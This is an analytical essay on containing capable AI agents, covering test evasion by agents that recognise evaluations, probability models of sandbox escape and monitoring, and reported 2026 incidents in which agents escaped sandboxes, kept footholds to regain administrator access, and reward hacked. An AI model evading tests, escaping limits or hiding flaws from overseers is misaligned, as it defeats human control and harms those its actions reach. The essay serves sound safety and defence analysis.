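Two years before these incidents, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that testing would fail for the agents that matter most, long-term planning agents. Cohen had earlier designed BoMAI, and his co-authors included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. A long-term planning agent chooses plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. It has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, because people could otherwise interfere with its plans.

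A tester could check whether a very capable agent of this kind would escape human control by giving it a real or fake chance to do so. If the chance is real, the agent may take it, so the test is unsafe. If the chance is fake, the agent may notice and behave well until a real one comes along, so a pass doesn't show that it would stay under control. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

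How uninformative a pass is depends on how well the agent recognises tests. Let r be the chance that it recognises one and behaves, and a the chance that it acts on an opportunity it takes to be real. A dangerous agent then passes with probability

r + (1 − r)(1 − a).

If a dangerous agent misbehaves in 80% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and it never recognises a test, it passes 20% of the time. A harmless agent always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds that the agent is harmless by five. If the dangerous agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass barely changes the odds. Repeating the test helps less than one might hope, because whatever gave away the first test will probably give away the others. But a failure is informative however often a dangerous agent recognises tests, since a harmless agent wouldn't have failed.

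In July 2026, UK AISI's and OpenAI's agents both targeted outsiders during tests, which confirmed the warning that tests can be unsafe. AISI now holds, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The year's safer tests were still informative. Even without a live connection, the replays could distinguish a model that responds to a lack of permission from one that needs to be told explicitly that its target is real. Observation during training also helped. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

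Testers can also make r smaller. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test harness whose runs none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment. AISI tested whether Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 would sabotage research, and found no sabotage. It cautioned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

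Anthropic's audits suggest that test awareness is becoming harder to avoid. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures for how often a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These percentages are not values of r, because awareness may have made the choice better or worse. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

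Anthropic's audits before release gave it no warning of misconduct as severe as the PyPI attack. When it compared its two versions of Mythos 5, the one it released scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that both had no solution within scope and gave mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real. OpenAI likewise found that its existing evaluations had missed the failures of its long-running model.

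These failures have a more ordinary explanation than the one Cohen and colleagues feared. Anthropic attributes its own failures to audits that didn't recreate the right conditions. It doesn't claim that Mythos 5 recognised the audits and hid its tendencies. Testers can add the missing conditions, and Anthropic is now adding runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. Testers will never have a complete list of conditions, but they can learn about a model that fails openly whenever they find the right ones.

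Cohen and colleagues wrote about an agent that chooses when to fail. The 2026 results can't show that tests would expose such an agent, because it would be among the models that passed. The invoice company would face the same difficulty if it let the agent pay real invoices of up to $50 and watched for theft. Any theft at that level would cost the company little, but a patient agent would have little reason to steal $50 if a few months of honesty might earn it control of $20,000 a day.

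## How does growing capability shift the balance?

The invoice company will probably replace its model several times, since each new one reads damaged files better than the last. Its sandbox, payment rules and email templates may stay the same. A restriction that was adequate for the old model can then be inadequate for the new one.

### More skill and more attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of getting past a limit each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

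1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, and 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance. If the next model is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, a hundred attempts have about a 10% chance.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
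| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

While p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on n times p. Making p ten times larger therefore raises the risk about as much as making ten times as many attempts. If a company switches to the better model and also runs ten times as many copies, the risk rises from 1% to 63%. The company may do both for ordinary business reasons, without anyone checking the sandbox again.

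Attempts by copies of one model aren't independent, because the copies tend to think of the same things. If a limit has no flaw that the model can recognise, the millionth attempt will fail like the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for ordinary technical tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those patterns held over more attempts, repetition would help only with the mixed third. But METR normally runs each task just six times, so a model that would succeed once in 10,000 attempts would look like one that always fails. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, probably overstates what repetition adds. Greater skill is dangerous either way, because it can let a model sometimes succeed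 where it used to always fail.

Monitoring changes the calculation. Suppose each attempt also has a chance d of setting off an alarm, and staff stop everything when it sounds. The chance that the model gets out before they catch it is then roughly

p / (p + d).

With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1%, the model gets out about 1% of the time, however many attempts it would otherwise have made. Monitoring therefore works well against many attempts, but less well against skill. A model ten times as skilled gets out about 9% of the time, and if it also looks ordinary enough to reduce d to 0.1%, it gets out half the time. These figures assume that staff act on the alarm, but OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert in June.

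### What a second limit adds

A second limit greatly reduces the risk if the model has to get past both in the same attempt. If two independent limits each fail once in 10,000 attempts, both fail together once in 100 million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is then 0.01%, compared with 63% for a single limit. If a more capable model is ten times as likely to get past each limit, its chance per attempt is a hundred times higher, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 1%. That is still far lower than either model's chance against a single limit.

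Most of the benefit of a second limit disappears if agents can keep their progress. If one agent gets past the first limit and leaves a way through, others only have to get past the second. In 10,000 attempts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of no success is about 37% and the chance of exactly one is also about 37%. That leaves a 26% chance of the two or more successes the group needs. Wiping the environment after each session can bring the chance of getting past both limits back down to 0.01%, provided the wipe reaches everything the agents can write to.

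OpenAI's agents did keep their progress. According to OpenAI, they left key material in the package store, besides the message board, and on 19 July agents running a different model used that material to make themselves administrators again.

Two limits can also fail together if they depend on the same component. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds a flaw in that component that defeats both limits. This flaw is ten times harder to find than a flaw in either limit alone, but it raises the chance that 10,000 attempts succeed from 0.01% to about 10%. If the shared flaw is as easy to find as the others, the chance returns to 63%, and the second limit adds almost no protection.

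The package store was one such component. The agents could reach it and it could reach the internet, so a flaw in it gave them a way around both the sandbox and the network controls. OpenAI now says that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It is redesigning its research systems on the assumption that any single machine or service may be compromised.

### What changed between model generations

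In the calculation, skill and willingness to try are separate quantities, but OpenAI's experience with the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that they rose together. When its previous models met a sandbox boundary, they stopped and returned to the user. In the speedrun, they gave up on posting to GitHub, whereas the long-running model took about an hour to find a flaw. OpenAI describes the earlier models as less persistent and says they didn't manage to find vulnerabilities.

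The sandbox's good record with those models is therefore weak evidence of its strength, because they had hardly tested it. OpenAI compared the models on a single task and didn't report the number of runs, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from persistence rather than skill. The distinction hardly matters to a security team, because either one would make the old record misleading.

AISI made a similar mistake with internet access. It had judged open access an acceptable risk in cyber tests of earlier models, and admits that it did not "revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive people. For internet access, AISI already had a remedy in the finer network controls it used in all its other evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting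 incident* (2026) notes that by October, open access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

Such judgements are easy to keep for too long because nothing visible happens when they become wrong. A company could retest its sandbox whenever it changes the model, the harness or the number of agents, rather than on a fixed schedule. Retesting would have caught AISI's problem only if the testers had also asked what a persistent agent could do with access that everyone considered harmless.

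### How long a task models can complete

METR measures the growth of capability by the length of task a model can finish. It calls this length a "time horizon", although the figure describes the difficulty of the task. It isn't how far ahead the model plans, or how long it can work alone. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

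P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the experts' time and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model has a 50% chance.

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January 2026 she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that seemed much too low to her.

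METR's tasks had become too short to distinguish the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that all measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

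The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The past year's growth falls in the range where longer tasks are harder.

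Nobody has shown that skill at escaping a sandbox grows at the same rate, but there is some reason to expect it to grow quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update found the strongest progress on tasks whose results a program can check. Outcome reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and escaping a sandbox is one of them, since a program can check whether a connection opened. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. If this unevenness lasts, models will improve faster at finding flaws than at helping people decide whether to trust a long piece of work.

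Longer tasks also tend to need more access. A repair that takes an hour can often be done without a network connection, but a week's software project usually needs outside packages, test servers and other people's documents. A company will therefore have to loosen its restrictions to get the most from a better model.

Human approval becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more work. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. Suppose an agent needs 8 hours for a task that would take a person 40, and a reviewer needs one hour for every ten hours of human work replaced. Each task then takes four hours to review, so one reviewer can keep up with two agents. A company with twenty agents would need ten reviewers, and it may be reluctant to pay for them if it bought the agents to save on wages.

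### Can developers keep to short-term systems?

Developers could try to avoid long-range goals by building only systems with short-term goals. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that future people assisted by short-term AI systems might be a match for an AI system with long-term goals. A reply supported research in this direction but pointed out that the policy could easily drift.

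At any time, developers can train systems to pursue goals only up to some maximum horizon. A cautious company builds systems that work up to that limit and calls them short-term. A company that cares only about profit would do the same, because it can't yet train systems that work over anything longer. When the limit grows from an hour to a week, both companies move to a week, and the cautious one may not notice that its policy has changed.

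A company that stays somewhat behind the frontier gains little time. If the longest feasible training horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's task lengths do, a company that kept to half the maximum would be 3.6 months behind, and one that kept to a tenth would be a year behind.

The reply's alternative was to choose a long task and try to solve it with systems trained only over a shorter, fixed horizon. MONA is a small example, since it trains a model one step at a time on a job with several steps. A fixed horizon doesn't change over time, but a company that adopts one may lose to competitors. An advantage equal to just a 50% increase in computing power could be enough to make almost everyone use long-horizon training. A widely shared view that systems trained this way are more dangerous might still deter them.

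The best counterargument is economic. As training horizons lengthen, the training signal gets weaker, suitable data gets scarcer and each attempt costs more. The most profitable horizon might stay far shorter than any plan to take over the world would require. Shah's prediction that training will cover a week or a month at most depends on such a ceiling. It is consistent with the recent record, in which a few of Beam's training attempts lasted over six hours, long by past standards but well short of a week. The drift argument shows that the ceiling would come from cost, and a company shouldn't count it as a safety policy.

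### Reviews and capability thresholds

Evaluators and developers handle the shift mainly by checking at intervals whether models have become too capable for their safeguards. METR's October 2026 review attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited capabilities, so much of the present reassurance depends on what models can't do. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

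The review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, though it made no redactions. The review's conclusion is reassuring about July's models but is much weaker evidence about their successors. If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, then safeguards or alignment will have to keep it low as ability grows, and METR was less sure of both.

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. It also considers catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about "likely" to be mitigated, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is severe, undetected and present in all circumstances. A model with a well-hidden long-range goal would belong to the second category.

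A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that a model needs closer attention or stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one for the automation of AI research. This ability matters for containment because a model that does a company's research may work on the company's training systems and monitors, which would give it far more access than an agent that processes a customer's invoices. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

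The disagreement shows that a developer may pass a threshold without being sure that it has. Kinniment and colleagues also say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. If capability grows tenfold a year, it roughly triples in six months, so a company that tests twice a year needs to set its threshold at about a third of that level or lower.

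Outside assessment has also begun to cover agents that developers use themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran in those two months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that such agents might start operating outside their developer's control. The pilot is a useful start, but the Hugging Face attack, by a model that OpenAI never meant to release, came less than four months after the assessment period ended.

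### Which defences could keep pace?

A model that can find a way out of a sandbox can also help the people who run the sandbox find its weaknesses. OpenAI told the maker of the package store about the previously unknown flaws its agents had found there, and helped check the repairs. It is now developing tools that use its models to attack its research systems regularly, so that staff can fix weaknesses before an agent exploits them.

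Defenders can greatly reduce the risk of escape by searching for flaws first. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. If the defender makes 50,000 attempts and repairs the flaw once it is found, the flaw has only a 0.7% chance of surviving. Agents that later make 10,000 attempts then have about a 0.4% chance of getting through, compared with 63% if nobody had searched. The defender can also read and change the source code, which a contained agent normally can't.

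This advantage lasts only while the defender's model is at least as capable as the one in the sandbox. A new model may find flaws that the old one would have missed, so the defender has to repeat the search with the new model, which nobody yet has reason to trust. If it had a long-range goal, it might leave some flaws out of its report. Staff could easily check the flaws it reported but wouldn't know about the rest. To detect omissions, they could plant some flaws of their own and see whether the model reports them, or give the same search to models from several developers.

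Defenders also have to install the fixes. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of a machine through an operating-system flaw that was already public. Searching harder for flaws would not have helped, because the machine was still running a vulnerable version. If fixes were installed faster, AI-assisted defence could plausibly keep pace with attacks on sandboxes, network gateways and other technical limits made of ordinary software. It does little to stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have, such as permission to email suppliers.

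Machine-checked proofs could make some technical limits hold however skilled the attacker is. Engineers state exactly what a program must never do, and a proof checker verifies each step of a proof that the code can't do it, whatever input it receives. For attacks that the proof covers, p stays at zero as models become more skilled. The work has been too expensive for most software, and a proof may need redoing when the code changes, so models that write proofs cheaply would make the method practical for more programs. The most suitable programs are small and rarely change, such as the part of a system that keeps virtual machines apart, or the check that refuses payments above the invoice agent's daily limit.

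A proof covers only what the engineers stated. It wouldn't have revealed the connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open, because flawless software can still be set up wrongly. It may also leave out the timing signals that worried Lampson. A payment program proven never to exceed $20,000 a day will still pay a false invoice for $19,000.

Better alignment training reduces how often models try to get past their limits, which lowers n in the formula and can offset a rise in p. Newer Claude models did severe harm in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's hacking exercise, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. If skill at escaping grew as fast as METR's task lengths, that improvement would offset about five months of growth. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI saw with its production instructions and harness would offset about two years. These rough comparisons suggest that a single round of better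 training won't offset growing capability for long.

Alignment training is particularly important for instructed limits. It also helps with channels that have to stay open, such as email, where no filter can recognise every misleading message. If a model is merely persistent, developers can measure the improvement and could keep up by training each new version on harder cases. They couldn't do this if the model hid a long-range goal by passing the tests.

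As models grow more capable, human approval will probably fall behind unless other models help with it. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews commands that need special permission and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. The reviewing model can improve with each generation and doesn't get tired. But the agents in those records had not been trying to get past this reviewer, and a reviewer from the same family as the agent may fail to recognize the same risks.

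People will also have less time to intervene. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went from running code on one machine to having administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. That one-hour response is quick enough for a 13-hour attack. But if a later group of agents worked ten times as fast, the same steps would take less than 80 minutes, leaving less than 20 minutes to spare, and a single missed call could use that up. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the alert.
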